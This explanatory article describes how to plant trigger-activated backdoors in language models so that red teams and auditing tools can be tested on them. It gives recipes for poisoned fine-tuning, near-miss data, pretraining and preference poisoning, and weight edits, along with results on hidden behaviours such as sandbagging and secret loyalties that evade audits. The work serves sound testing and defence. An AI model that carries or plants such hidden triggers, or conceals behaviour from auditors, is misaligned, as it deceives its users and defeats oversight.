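# Planting trigger-activated backdoors in language models to test red-teamers

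## What a planted backdoor is and why testers are given one

A backdoor, or trojan, is a behaviour that someone has deliberately put into a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input has a particular feature, called the trigger. The behaviour itself is called the payload. In a language model, a program that produces text in reply to text, the trigger might be an odd phrase at the start of a question, and the payload a wrong capital city or an advertisement at the end of an otherwise good answer. Without the trigger, the model answers much as any other would, so its owner has no reason to suspect it in ordinary use. Most research treats backdoors as sabotage, but they can also be used to test people and tools that look for flaws. A builder who plants a harmless backdoor knows what is wrong with the model and can check whether testers find it. The testers may be a red team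 (people who look for flaws in a system, often by attacking it), an auditor or a piece of detection software.

The need for such a test target comes from a weakness in any search that turns up nothing. Suppose a red team spends two weeks on a model and reports no hidden behaviour. Either the model has none, or it has one and the team missed it, and the report reads the same in both cases. What the empty report is worth depends on how often the team would have found a flaw that was there. If p is the share of models with a flaw, d is the share of flaws that the team finds, and the team never raises a false alarm, then the chance that a flaw remains after an empty report is

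p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

Suppose p is 10%. A team that finds nine in ten flaws lowers the chance to about 1%, but one that finds one in ten lowers it only to about 9%. Researchers can measure d, the share of flaws a team finds, by testing the team on models with known flaws, but not through an ordinary audit, because nobody knows how many flaws there were to find.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) makes the same point about audits for misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour that a model's developers did not intend. The paper says such audits assume that existing techniques can detect the problem, and it cites an experiment by Marks and colleagues that cast doubt on this assumption. One group trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and not reveal it. Other teams then audited the model without knowing the objective. Several identified it,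 but they relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without access to the data failed.

Planting behaviours in many models lets researchers measure how often an investigator finds them. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours among them and had another language model investigate each one 16 times. With ordinary chat access, the investigator's ten final guesses included the right behaviour in 35.5% of runs. Success varied widely by behaviour, with the investigator identifying one in 60 of 64 runs and another in only 17.

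These figures are meaningful only under three conditions. First, testers must not know which models have a backdoor. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), which planted deliberate underperformance in some models, warns that a technique's success once everyone knows which models were altered is weak evidence that it would have worked beforehand. Second, some models must have no backdoor, because otherwise a tester who reported one in every model would get a perfect score. Third, the planted behaviour must actually be present. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models before using them, requiring the documented behaviour to appear on more than half of the prompts meant to provoke it and far more often than in a control model. Seven passed, so a tester who found nothing in one of the other six might have been right.

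### History

Researchers first studied backdoors as a threat to people who buy or download models, and the early examples were image classifiers. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a network to recognise American road signs but to mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign when it bore a particular sticker, such as a yellow Post-it note. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by less than 1%, so a customer who tested the network on their own pictures would have accepted it. In February 2019 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, announced TrojAI, a programme to detect such networks. It started in 2020 with images and later added language models, according to its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026). Entrants in a 2022 public contest, the Trojan Detection Challenge, had to sort clean image models from trojaned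 ones (Mazeika, Hendrycks et al., 2023). In the next edition, they received a language model containing thousands of trojans and had to find the triggers, according to *TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)* (2023), a notice from NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that hosted it. They found it far easier to produce the planted outputs than to identify the planted triggers (Maloyan et al., *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, 2024). Other organisers have since run searches for planted triggers in five safety-trained chat models (*Competition Report*, 2024) and in models that write program code (one of the tasks in *MLRC-Bench*, 2025).

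### A worked example: "Quartz ledger:"

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, gives an example small enough to follow from beginning to end. Khilar started with SmolLM2-360M, an open language model with about 360 million weights. Weights are the numbers, arranged in large matrices, that determine what a model does with its input, and training adjusts them. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a narrower set of examples. Khilar fine-tuned SmolLM2-360M to answer questions about capital cities.

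People often include a guess in a question, such as asking for the capital of Peru and adding that they think it is Quito but are not sure. Most of Khilar's training examples teach the model to ignore the guess and give the correct answer, in this case Lima. In 12.5% of the examples, Khilar put the phrase "Quartz ledger:" before the question and changed the model's answer to agree with the user's guess, whether or not it was right. After training, the model still answers the Peru question with Lima, but it answers Quito if "Quartz ledger:" comes before the question.

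The payload here is agreement with the user, and the word "Quito" is only one instance of it. The backdoor is harder to find by accident than it looks, because a tester has to include both the trigger phrase and a wrong guess in the same prompt. If the tester uses the phrase but asks a plain question, the model has no guess to agree with, and a tester who guesses Lima will get Lima with or without the backdoor. Khilar also trained the model to keep answering honestly after lookalikes such as "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:", so that half the phrase would not trigger it.

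A tester has almost no chance of guessing the trigger phrase. Language models read text in tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. SmolLM2's vocabulary has 49,152 tokens, and the trigger "Quartz ledger:" uses four: "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and the colon. There are about 5.8 × 10¹⁸ possible four-token sequences, and trying them all at a thousand a second would take about 185 million years. A sensible tester would skip most of them as gibberish, but the tester doesn't know that the trigger has four tokens, or that there is a trigger at all.

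Whether a tester can do better than guess depends partly on access. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines three levels of access for attackers, and the definitions also apply to testers. A tester with black-box access can send the model inputs and read its outputs, but knows little or nothing else about it. White-box access means full knowledge of the system, including its training data, and grey-box access covers the cases in between. Auditors tend to use the terms less strictly. Sheshadri and colleagues, for example, call a tool white-box if it inspects or modifies the model's internals, whether or not the tester has seen the training data. Khilar's main result, a way to read part of the trigger from the weights without running the suspect model, is white-box in this looser sense.

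### Attack success, misfires and clean accuracy

Three rates describe how well a backdoor works. The builder needs two sets of test prompts, one with the trigger and one without.

- Attack success rate (ASR) = triggered prompts on which the payload appears ÷ all triggered prompts
- Misfire rate = untriggered prompts on which the payload appears ÷ all untriggered prompts
- Clean accuracy = untriggered prompts that the model answers correctly ÷ all untriggered prompts

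Khilar used 96 prompts of each kind, with capitals held out of training. Attack success was near 1.00, so the model followed the user's wrong suggestion practically every time it saw the phrase. Clean accuracy was about 0.88, roughly what the model scores without a backdoor. Clean accuracy matters as much as attack success because a backdoor that made the model visibly worse would alert an owner and, in a test, give the testers a hint they aren't meant to have.

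In this example, the misfire rate and clean accuracy measure nearly the same thing. An answer cannot both name the right capital and follow a wrong suggestion, so a clean accuracy of 0.88 means a misfire rate of at most 0.12. With other payloads, a model can misfire and still answer correctly. Reese and colleagues describe language models that, when the trigger is present, answer the question correctly and then advertise a fictional product. Such a model could add an advertisement to every answer, with or without the trigger, and still have perfect clean accuracy, so only the misfire rate would reveal the fault.

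Subtracting the misfire rate from the attack success rate measures the trigger's effect. Many language models sometimes accept a user's wrong suggestion even without a planted backdoor, so an attack success rate of 0.30 would mean little in a model that does this on 0.25 of untriggered prompts. For "Quartz ledger:" the difference is at least about 0.88. None of these rates measures how often the trigger appears in real use. If the trigger were the word "please", all three could be excellent and users would still encounter the payload every day. NIST's definition of a trojan therefore requires the trigger to be rare in the model's normal environment.

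### Behaviours that resemble backdoors

A jailbreak is a prompt that bypasses the restrictions on what a model will output. It exploits a gap that training happened to leave, whereas a backdoor is planted deliberately. The two can have the same effect. The triggers in the contest that *Competition Report* covers were phrases that undid a model's safety training, and to a user such a phrase would look like any other jailbreak. A red team that has found many jailbreaks has shown that it can find accidental gaps, but not yet that it could find something a builder took care to hide.

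Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has altered so that a model gets them wrong, typically by running an optimisation against the finished model. Gu and colleagues compare them to bugs in a model that nobody has tampered with, whereas a backdoor is put there deliberately. They also expected backdoors to remain possible even if adversarial examples could be prevented, because neural networks are meant to recognise features of an input and treat them specially. Testers can find it hard to tell the two apart. Reese and colleagues note that if a coloured patch on a picture makes a classifier fail, the patch may be the planted trigger or an adversarial one that the tester's own search produced. TrojAI's model builders therefore tried to make their networks resistant to adversarial examples, so that a patch that worked was more likely to be the planted trigger.

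Some hidden behaviours have no trigger. A model may flatter its users in most conversations and deny it when asked. This behaviour counts as hidden because nobody has disclosed it, but its misfire rate is about as high as its attack success rate, so a tester who talks to the model for long enough will see it. In AuditBench, the investigator reliably identified flattery and self-promotion through ordinary prompting, although the models rarely confessed. Ordinary prompting would not reveal a backdoor triggered by "Quartz ledger:". Other behaviours in AuditBench, such as opposition to AI regulation, may surface only in specific contexts, which makes them more like a backdoor with a topic as its trigger.

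The definition is hardest to apply to a model that gives worse answers on one topic because its training data on that topic were poor. If the capital-city model had learned its Central Asian geography from an old atlas, it might name Almaty as Kazakhstan's capital every time, although the capital moved in 1997, and still get nearly every other country right. A feature of the input would trigger one specific wrong answer, and the rates would match those of a well-made backdoor. But it would not be a backdoor, because nobody put the behaviour there on purpose. Querying the model cannot show whether the behaviour was planted, because a saboteur could have produced exactly the same answers.

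Reese and colleagues met this problem throughout TrojAI. A network that consistently misclassifies one category may contain a trojan or may just be badly trained, and many of the detectors' false alarms were ordinary errors. They use the term "natural trojans" for weaknesses that a model picks up from shortcuts in its data, such as always associating cows with grass, and note that an attacker could exploit these as readily as planted ones. The builder of a test target has a record of its training and can say whether a reported flaw is the planted one. A tester who reports the Almaty error has still found something true about the model, so it would be harsh to count the report as a false alarm. Accurate targets make such disputes rarer, which is one reason TrojAI's builders aimed for high accuracy. Khilar's model, with an accuracy of 0.88, gets about one in eight untriggered questions wrong,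 and a tester would have to distinguish the planted flaw from all of those errors.

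## How poisoned fine-tuning makes a behaviour conditional

Builders usually plant a backdoor by poisoned fine-tuning, which means training a model on a mixture of ordinary examples and examples that pair the trigger with the payload. In this data set, the right response depends on whether the trigger is present. Ordinary training adjusts the model's weights to reproduce that dependence, so builders do not need to alter the training program.

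### The steps

Khilar's capital-city model makes a convenient illustration, because its data set is small.

1. Choose a trigger and a payload. Khilar chose "Quartz ledger:" and agreement with the user's guess.
2. Write the triggered pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt that contains the trigger and the response that the builder wants to see, such as Quito for the Peru question.
3. Add ordinary examples, which have no trigger and a proper response. Khilar used 12 examples for each of 171 capitals, or 2,052 in all, and about 256 of them carried the trigger.
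4. Add near-miss examples, which resemble the triggered ones but keep the proper response. "Quartz tally:" followed by an honest answer is one.
5. Train. Khilar's program went through the data six times in batches of eight, which comes to about 1,500 adjustments of the weights.
6. Measure attack success, misfires and clean accuracy on prompts that were not in the training data. Khilar kept back 24 capitals for this. If a rate falls short, the builder changes the data or trains for longer, and measures again.

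### What training minimises

Training works by reducing a number called the loss, which measures how far the model's outputs are from the target responses. For a backdoor, Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AutoBackdoor*, write the loss as a clean term plus a weighted triggered term:

L = Σ ℓ(x, y) + λ Σ ℓ(x̃, y*)

The clean sum runs over ordinary prompts x and their proper responses y. The triggered sum runs over prompts x̃ that contain the trigger, each with the payload y* as its target, and λ sets how much a triggered example counts relative to an ordinary one. The loss on a single example, ℓ, is the cross-entropy, which adds up the negative logarithms of the probabilities the model gives to each token of the target response. If the target token is "Quito" and the model gives it a probability of 2%, that token adds 3.9 to the loss. At 98% it adds 0.02.

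The triggered term trains the model to produce the payload. On its own, it would train the model to do so all the time, because it does not penalise the payload when the trigger is absent. The clean term adds that penalty and also helps the model retain its ability to do ordinary tasks. With λ = 1, the whole expression is the loss for fine-tuning on a mixed data set, and the builder controls the balance through the number of triggered examples. Setting λ to 2 has much the same effect as including every triggered example twice.

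A simplified calculation shows why the model comes to depend on the trigger. Suppose that the prompts differ only in whether they include "Quartz ledger:", that a share ρ of them do, and that the model has to choose between the right capital and the user's wrong guess. A model that ignores the phrase cannot distinguish the two kinds of prompt, so the best it can do is to follow the guess with probability ρ every time. Its average loss is then

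H(ρ) = −ρ ln ρ − (1 − ρ) ln(1 − ρ)

At Khilar's rate of 12.5% this loss is 0.38, whereas a model that detects the phrase can bring its loss close to zero. Training therefore favours weights that detect it. At a rate of 1% the average saving is only 0.06 per example, but the total saving over a data set with M triggered examples is roughly M(1 + ln(1/ρ)) when ρ is small, so adding more ordinary data to the same triggered examples does not reduce the total. Real prompts also differ in ways other than the phrase, and a model can memorise individual examples, so the calculation shows what training favours but not how many examples a builder needs.

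Some builders add a third term to keep the model close to the original. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models to favour a particular politician under narrow conditions, and penalised any change in the models' behaviour on a sample of everyday conversations. The penalty was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ P(v) ln(P(v)/Q(v)), where P(v) and Q(v) are the probabilities that the original and the new model give to each possible next token v. It is zero when the two models give the same probabilities. For the paper's main models, it averaged less than 0.006 per token on everyday conversations, so the training barely changed how the models behaved there.

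### Why near-miss examples are needed

The clean and triggered terms define how the model should behave with and without the trigger, but not what counts as the trigger. If Khilar had trained on only triggered and ordinary examples, several rules would have fitted the data equally well. The table shows what four of them would produce.

| Rule the model might learn | "Quartz ledger:" | "Quartz tally:" | "Basalt ledger:" | No phrase |
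|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any phrase before the question | payload | payload | payload | honest |
| The word "Quartz" | payload | payload | honest | honest |
| The word "ledger" | payload | honest | payload | honest |
| Both words together | payload | honest | honest | honest |

The rules agree on "Quartz ledger:" and on prompts with no phrase, so those examples don't distinguish between them. Adding examples with "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:" that have honest answers eliminates every rule except the one that requires both words. Khilar also made these decoys as frequent as the trigger, because otherwise a detection tool could have passed the test just by detecting that some phrase at the start of the prompt was special.

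TrojAI's builders ran into the same problem with pictures. They wanted a coloured patch to make a network misclassify one class of road sign as another, but a network can reduce its loss more simply by learning to recognise the patch alone. Reese and colleagues report that the builders therefore put the working patch on signs of other classes, keeping the correct label, and put wrong or non-functioning patches on some of the clean pictures. The network then had to learn the combination of patch and sign. Some triggers worked only in one position or one colour, such as a red polygon that had no effect in blue. Their account covers image classifiers, but a text model can take the same shortcuts.

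Lamerton and Roger measured how much near misses contribute. The behaviour they planted was meant to appear only when the user expressed certain views and those views favoured a particular politician. Their near misses were conversations that had the right politician but not the views, or the views but a different politician. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B, an open chat model, with and without these examples. With them, the behaviour stayed off in 98.5% of new conversations that lacked the views and in all of those about another politician. Without them, the figures fell to 78.0% and 81.0%. Most of the failures with other politicians involved people who resembled the intended one, which suggests that the model had learned to favour a type of politician. The language model that scored these conversations was prone to false alarms, and Lamerton and Roger think the 81% may be nearer 87%, but that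 is still a large drop from 100%. The near misses may also have reduced the attack's success rate, which was 69.5% with them and 77.0% without, though the margins of error overlap.

Near misses also take time to work, because a model can learn the payload well before it learns when to withhold it. Lamerton and Roger planted a much simpler backdoor, with the sentence "I'm getting fed up with this sunset" as its trigger and a one-line declaration of love for the politician as its payload. Attack success jumped between 640 and 832 training examples and reached 100% by 896. Misfires peaked at 21% at around 1,024 examples and didn't fall to 1% until 16,000. A builder who stopped at about 1,000 examples because attack success was perfect would have a model that produced the payload on about one in five untriggered prompts.

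### A recipe with counts

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) combine all of these elements in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*. They needed models with known backdoors to test a detection method, so they built four from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model with about seven billion weights. They used full fine-tuning, which lets every weight change. Ordinary examples from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and responses, made up 90% of the training data. They split the other 10% about evenly between triggered examples and near misses, so only about 5% of the data taught the payload.

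Their data sets ranged from roughly 3,000 to 10,000 examples. A set of 6,400 would contain 5,760 ordinary examples, 320 triggered ones and 320 near misses. With 32 examples per batch, one pass takes 200 steps, and the average batch holds about 29 ordinary examples and between one and two of each other kind. Haselhorst and colleagues trained each model until its backdoor worked reliably, rather than for a fixed number of steps. Early in training, they too saw the backdoor misfire on many untriggered prompts.

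In the main example, the trigger is a message that expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. The model ignores the user's request and replies with one of 30 quotations from Voldemort, the villain of the books. The near misses are similar messages paired with ordinary, helpful answers. Neither a calm question about Hogwarts nor a gushing message about some other series should activate the backdoor. After training, the model produced a quotation for every triggered test prompt and for none of the others. Another of the four backdoors should activate only when the user both claims to work for the federal government and asks for a position on policy. A message that meets just one of these conditions is a near miss, and without such examples the model could easily learn to respond to one condition alone.

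### How many triggered examples

The 5% in this recipe is a poisoning rate, the share of training examples that pair the trigger with the payload. Researchers often report such rates, but the number of triggered examples seems to matter more. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, another open chat model, to drop its usual refusals when a trigger was present. They varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. For a given number of triggered examples, attack success stayed about the same even though the poisoning rate changed greatly. They found the same pattern when fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service.

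Lamerton and Roger's results agree. They kept the model's exposures to poisoned examples at about 48,000 while adding more and more ordinary conversation. Attack success was 61.5% when the poisoned share was 12.5%, 64.5% at half that share and 55.5% at a quarter of it. Chance could easily produce these differences. The proportion can matter in other settings, however. TrojAI's team trained game-playing agents on many mixtures of clean and poisoned experience, and Reese and colleagues report that each backdoor tended to have a "sweet spot" in the mixture, which depended on the game, the trigger, the behaviour and the training method.

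Published poisoning rates are also hard to compare because researchers calculate them differently. Li and colleagues report a rate of 20% for 200 poisoned examples mixed with 1,000 clean ones, although the poisoned examples are only a sixth of the mixture. The 10% in Haselhorst and colleagues' recipe includes the near misses. Anyone who wants to reproduce a test target therefore needs the raw counts.

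### Other ways to plant a backdoor

A builder can also poison a model before fine-tuning, during pretraining, the first and longest stage of development, when the model learns to predict the next token in a vast collection of documents. Souly and colleagues pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data. Each poisoned document began with normal text, followed by the trigger and a stretch of gibberish. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. A hundred documents were not enough. For the model with 13 billion weights, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

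Computing, rather than data, is the main constraint on building a test target this way, because each new backdoor requires a whole pretraining run. In some experiments, Souly and colleagues avoided the full run by resuming the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, from a copy saved halfway through. The payload in these runs was a switch from English to German, and phrases that merely resembled the trigger did not set it off. Pretraining also limits the choice of payload. The model has not yet learned to answer questions or follow instructions, so Souly and colleagues picked payloads they could measure in running text.

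Poisoned preference data work less directly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses and mark the one they prefer. A separate network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices, and the language model is then trained to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. To plant a backdoor, the builder adds the trigger to some of the prompts and marks the response with the payload as the better one. The reward model learns to favour the payload when the trigger is present, and training on its scores teaches the language model to produce the payload. Souly and colleagues credit Rando and Tramèr with demonstrating this in 2023, and organisers of the 2024 contest over safety-trained chat models used it to plant their triggers. The builder has less control than when fine-tuning on written examples, because the language model never sees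 the exact response it should give and both models must learn the link between trigger and payload. The method is more realistic, however, for studying whether testers could catch someone who had tampered with the feedback.

Low-rank adapters (LoRA) reduce the memory needed for fine-tuning by training far fewer numbers, without changing the training data. The builder freezes a large weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model uses W + BA. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers. An adapter of rank 16, the size that Lamerton and Roger used, adjusts 131,072, or less than 1% as many. The builder can also remove the adapter to recover the original model, which makes it easy to compare the two. Restricting training to an adapter could in principle make a complicated behaviour harder to learn. Lamerton and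 Roger doubt that it did so in their case, because training with the same kind of adapter quickly produced the simple "sunset" backdoor. That evidence is indirect, and training the same complicated behaviour with and without an adapter would be a better test.

An attacker can also plant a backdoor by editing a model's weights directly, which takes very little data. Reese and colleagues' method, BadEdit, planted backdoors in two older language models using 15 clean examples and a triggered version of each. Attack success was often close to 100%, with a negligible loss of ordinary performance. In November 2026, Zeng, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft reported a still smaller edit in *Lazare, veni foras*. They changed seven of more than 12,000 neurons, the small units that make up a network's layers, in a model with eight billion weights that operates a computer through typed commands. They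 fitted the edit on 23 sample sessions. The model then produced the payload, a short fixed command, in at least 98.8% of triggered tests and in none of the untriggered ones.

The method did less well elsewhere. On Qwen3.6-27B, an edit of six neurons reached 51.0% when fitted on 23 sessions, and fitting on 2,393 sessions raised this to 83.7%. When Zeng and colleagues ran an edited model in a format not used during fitting, it gave exactly the intended command 40% of the time. Their payloads were also only a few tokens long. Reese and colleagues cite work in which editing made a topic, such as computer science, trigger a complex behaviour, but most published successes pair a specific phrase with a short output.

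Poisoned fine-tuning is therefore the natural choice for most test targets. It needs a few hundred triggered examples, while editing may need only a few dozen, but the builder can use near misses to control how closely an input must match the trigger, and the payload can be any behaviour that someone can write examples of. There is still good reason to use several routes in one set of targets, because each may leave its own marks in the weights, and a detection tool could learn to spot those marks instead of the backdoors. Haselhorst and colleagues tested their method on models that different groups had built in different ways, so that no quirk of a single procedure could explain its success.

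### Choosing the payload

The simplest payload is a fixed string. A short program can count how often it appears, and it almost never turns up by chance. TrojAI's early language models used a set phrase as the trigger and a set response as the payload. Reese and colleagues found these models too easy to detect, because they had memorised the phrases word for word.

TrojAI's builders then kept the fixed trigger but chose a payload that changes the meaning of the response without fixing its wording. They used an open Llama model to write altered versions of the answers in a public question set, so the training data contained both an ordinary and a poisoned answer to the same question. In the model that advertises after a correct answer, the poisoned answers promote a fictional product related to the question. Someone who asks how to remove a wine stain might get sound advice and then a recommendation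 for an imaginary detergent. The finished model had learned to advertise rather than just memorise slogans, since it wrote advertisements that were not in its training data, many of them suited to the question.

Testers find this kind of payload harder to recognise because no two instances share the same words. The builder can no longer measure attack success with a text search and needs a person or another language model to judge each response. Lamerton and Roger checked their automatic judge against 50 conversations they had labelled by hand. Its labels matched theirs on 45, and all five errors were false alarms, which would make both attack success and misfires look higher than they were. The Voldemort quotations are a compromise, because the model has 30 possible outputs and so does not keep repeating itself, but a program can still check for each of them.

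It is less clear whether a change in meaning also takes more training. Lamerton and Roger needed about 60,000 conversations to reach 70% attack success with their political behaviour, compared with fewer than 900 examples for the fixed declaration of love, and they attributed the difference to the complexity of the payload. But the trigger was also more complex, since the model had to judge a user's views over a whole conversation, and the payload was something chat models normally refuse to produce. Li and colleagues trained models to include a brand recommendation in freely worded answers with only 200 poisoned examples, so open wording alone does not seem to explain why the political behaviour needed so many.

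The payload should also be something the model would rarely do without the backdoor. Li and colleagues used "fast food" as a trigger for recommending McDonald's, but many models would recommend McDonald's to someone asking about fast food anyway. The builder therefore has to ask a model without the backdoor the same questions for comparison.

A test target can use a harmless payload, such as an advertisement, even though a real saboteur would presumably want something worse. The tester's job is to find the hidden condition, and the payload only has to show when that condition holds. Naming the wrong capital city does this as well as a dangerous instruction would, and it is easy to check. Nobody is hurt if the model leaks or misfires, and the builder can share it freely. Two of the four models that Haselhorst and colleagues built have harmful payloads, one sexist and one emotionally manipulative.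 They chose not to release their harmful models or the triggered training data, so other researchers cannot try their own tools on those models. A harmful payload also makes failures harder to interpret, because if the model doesn't produce it, the trigger may be weak or the model's safety training may have suppressed the behaviour. The drawback of a harmless payload is that it may be easier to plant than the behaviour it represents, because it doesn't conflict with safety training.

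### Automating the work

Writing hundreds of triggered examples by hand is slow, so Li and colleagues built AutoBackdoor to automate it. A language model receives a topic and a payload, proposes a trigger phrase that would look natural in questions on that topic, and writes the poisoned examples. A checking step accepts each example, discards it or sends it back for revision, with at most three rounds of revision. The system then fine-tunes the target model. With 100 poisoned examples, the process took about 21 minutes on one graphics processor. Processor time cost about 30 cents, and using the language model cost about two cents.

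The results depended on the payload and the model. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded with two payloads, for each number of poisoned examples that Li and colleagues mixed with 1,000 ordinary ones.

| Payload | Model | 10 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends McDonald's | Llama-3.1-8B | 61 | 66 | 89 | 96 |
| Recommends McDonald's | Mistral-7B | 46 | 74 | 93 | 94 |
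| Recommends McDonald's | Qwen-2.5-7B | 31 | 63 | 82 | 95 |
| Calls McDonald's a famous AI company | Llama-3.1-8B | 25 | 90 | 95 | 98 |
| Calls McDonald's a famous AI company | Mistral-7B | 61 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Calls McDonald's a famous AI company | Qwen-2.5-7B | 13 | 23 | 44 | 63 |

Mistral learned the false claim from 50 examples, but Qwen had not learned it reliably from 200. The number of examples one model needs is therefore a poor guide to how many another needs, even when the two are of similar size.

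Automating the triggers made them harder to spot but did not make the backdoors stronger. With 100 examples on the Llama model, a handmade trigger at the start of the prompt reached 98% on the recommendation task, against 89% for the automatic one. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-4 to pick out suspicious prompts, it caught nearly all of those with a conspicuous handmade trigger but only 5–8% of those with an automatic one.

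The system worked least well on long documents. Li and colleagues tried to make a model recommend acceptance of any scientific paper that contained the trigger. When they poisoned the model before it had learned to review papers, attack success stayed below 23%, even with half of the data poisoned. Training the model on ordinary reviews first raised this to 56%. The researchers suspect that a short phrase has little influence in a text that long. The improvement suggests that a model has to be competent at a task before it can learn an exception to it.

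A builder of test targets would still have to add near misses, meaning prompts that almost match the trigger, to the training data. Li and colleagues' mixture for the McDonald's payloads contains poisoned examples and general instructions from Alpaca, but no near misses. Their measure of ordinary performance rates only the quality of untriggered answers, so it would not reveal whether the backdoor misfires.

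## Kinds of trigger, from rare strings to situations

A tester could in principle find a one-word trigger by trying every word in the dictionary, but that would not reveal a backdoor that works only when the model detects signs of an audit. The choice of trigger therefore determines which skills a test target measures. Triggers fall into six classes according to what the model has to recognise. The table defines each class by which changes to a triggered prompt should leave the payload in place and which should stop it from appearing.

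| Class | What the model must recognise | Payload should survive a change of | Payload should disappear with a change of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare or random tokens | A string that ordinary prompts almost never contain | Everything around the string | The string, even to a synonym |
| Ordinary words and idioms | A string that ordinary prompts do contain | Everything around the string | The string, even to a synonym |
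| Style or register | The manner in which someone writes | Wording, in the same manner | Manner, with the same request |
| Topic or meaning | What the text is about | Wording and tone | Subject |
| Context | A fact about the circumstances, such as the date | The evidence for the fact | The fact |
| The agent's own actions | Something the model did earlier | The user's messages | The earlier actions or their order |

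### Rare and random tokens

Rare words make reliable triggers. In *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) planted eight triggers in each of four diffusion language models, which can fill in many words of an answer at once instead of writing from left to right. Seven of the triggers were words such as "gallivanted", "kerfuffle" and "widdershins", and the eighth was an emoji. If "widdershins" appears anywhere in a message, the model replies that the moon is green cheese and circles the earth twice a day. All 32 backdoors reached an attack success rate of at least 0.87 on 100 new prompts, and each model averaged between 0.96 and 0.99. When the researchers removed the triggers from the same prompts, the planted behaviors disappeared.

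A rare string can also consist of common words, such as "mercury laboratory thermometer", one of TrojAI's triggers, or Khilar's "Quartz ledger:".

Nothing links "widdershins" to the moon, so a skilled interviewer has no advantage over a careless one in finding such a trigger. The tester needs a tool that searches through strings or inspects the weights, or a record of prompts that includes some with the trigger. A rare word is fairly easy to spot in such a record. Wang and colleagues tried ONION, an older tool that removes each word in turn and measures how much more predictable the rest of the prompt becomes to a small language model. The word it ranked most suspicious was the trigger in about 90% of triggered prompts. It was worse at detecting which prompts had a trigger. At a setting that flagged 5% of clean prompts, it caught only 56–59% of triggered ones.

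### Ordinary words and idioms

In *ContextBench*, Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) built three models whose triggers differ in length: "flower", "blooming flower" and "lovely blooming flower". They trained a small open model from Google's Gemma 2 family on multiple-choice science questions, some preceded by a short text. Half of these prefixes contained the trigger, and for those the researchers replaced the right answer with a wrong one. Accuracy could exceed 80% after prefixes without the trigger but was much lower when the trigger was present. The researchers report this drop instead of an attack success rate.

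They then ran two white-box search tools on the models. Both edit a prefix token by token and keep the edits that make a wrong answer more likely. The better one, Evolutionary Prompt Optimisation (EPO), found "flower" in 5.1% of cases, and the other found it in 2.5%. Neither found the two-word or three-word phrase. Graham and colleagues attribute this to the lack of any reward until the whole phrase is in place, so a tool that changes single tokens gets no signal that an edit has brought it closer.

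Each extra token makes a trigger much harder to find by blind guessing. With the vocabulary of Khilar's model and a thousand attempts a second, a tester would get through all single tokens in 49 seconds, all pairs in 28 days and all triples in about 3,800 years. A search that began with common phrases would reach "blooming flower" much sooner, because it is a likelier phrase than most pairs of tokens. A target with this kind of trigger tests coverage, meaning the range of natural prompts that a tester tries, and whether the tester notices when an answer goes wrong.

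### The trade-off between specificity and accidental firing

TrojAI's builders used both random words and common phrases, including phrases from common idioms, as triggers. Reese and colleagues report that the common phrases passed unnoticed, but users could type them innocently and set off the backdoor. Random words were more specific, though people were more likely to notice them.

Two quantities determine how often that happens. Let p be the trigger's natural frequency, the share of ordinary prompts that contain it by chance, and let a be the attack success rate. In a test of N prompts,

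expected accidental firings = Npa

chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − pa)ᴺ

The second formula assumes that the prompts are independent, so fifty variations on one question do not give a tester fifty independent chances to see the payload. When pa is small, a tester needs about 3/(pa) independent prompts for a 95% chance of seeing it by luck.

Wang and colleagues provide real values of p. They found the common word "given" in 23% of a set of ordinary coding instructions, "function" in 15% and "please" in 0.1%. The table shows what would happen if each word were a trigger that worked anywhere in a prompt and never failed (a = 1). The last row adds an imaginary phrase for comparison.

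| Trigger | p | Expected firings in 1,000 prompts | Chance of at least one | Prompts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "given" | 23% | 230 | almost 100% | 12 |
| "function" | 15% | 150 | almost 100% | 19 |
| "please" | 0.1% | 1 | 63% | about 3,000 |
| One-in-a-million phrase | 0.0001% | 0.001 | 0.1% | about 3 million |

A tester would quickly find the trigger word "given" without any skill, while ordinary conversation is unlikely to turn up the one-in-a-million phrase, however long it goes on. The trigger word "please" is awkward for a test builder because two equally good testers who each send 1,000 prompts could easily get different results by luck.

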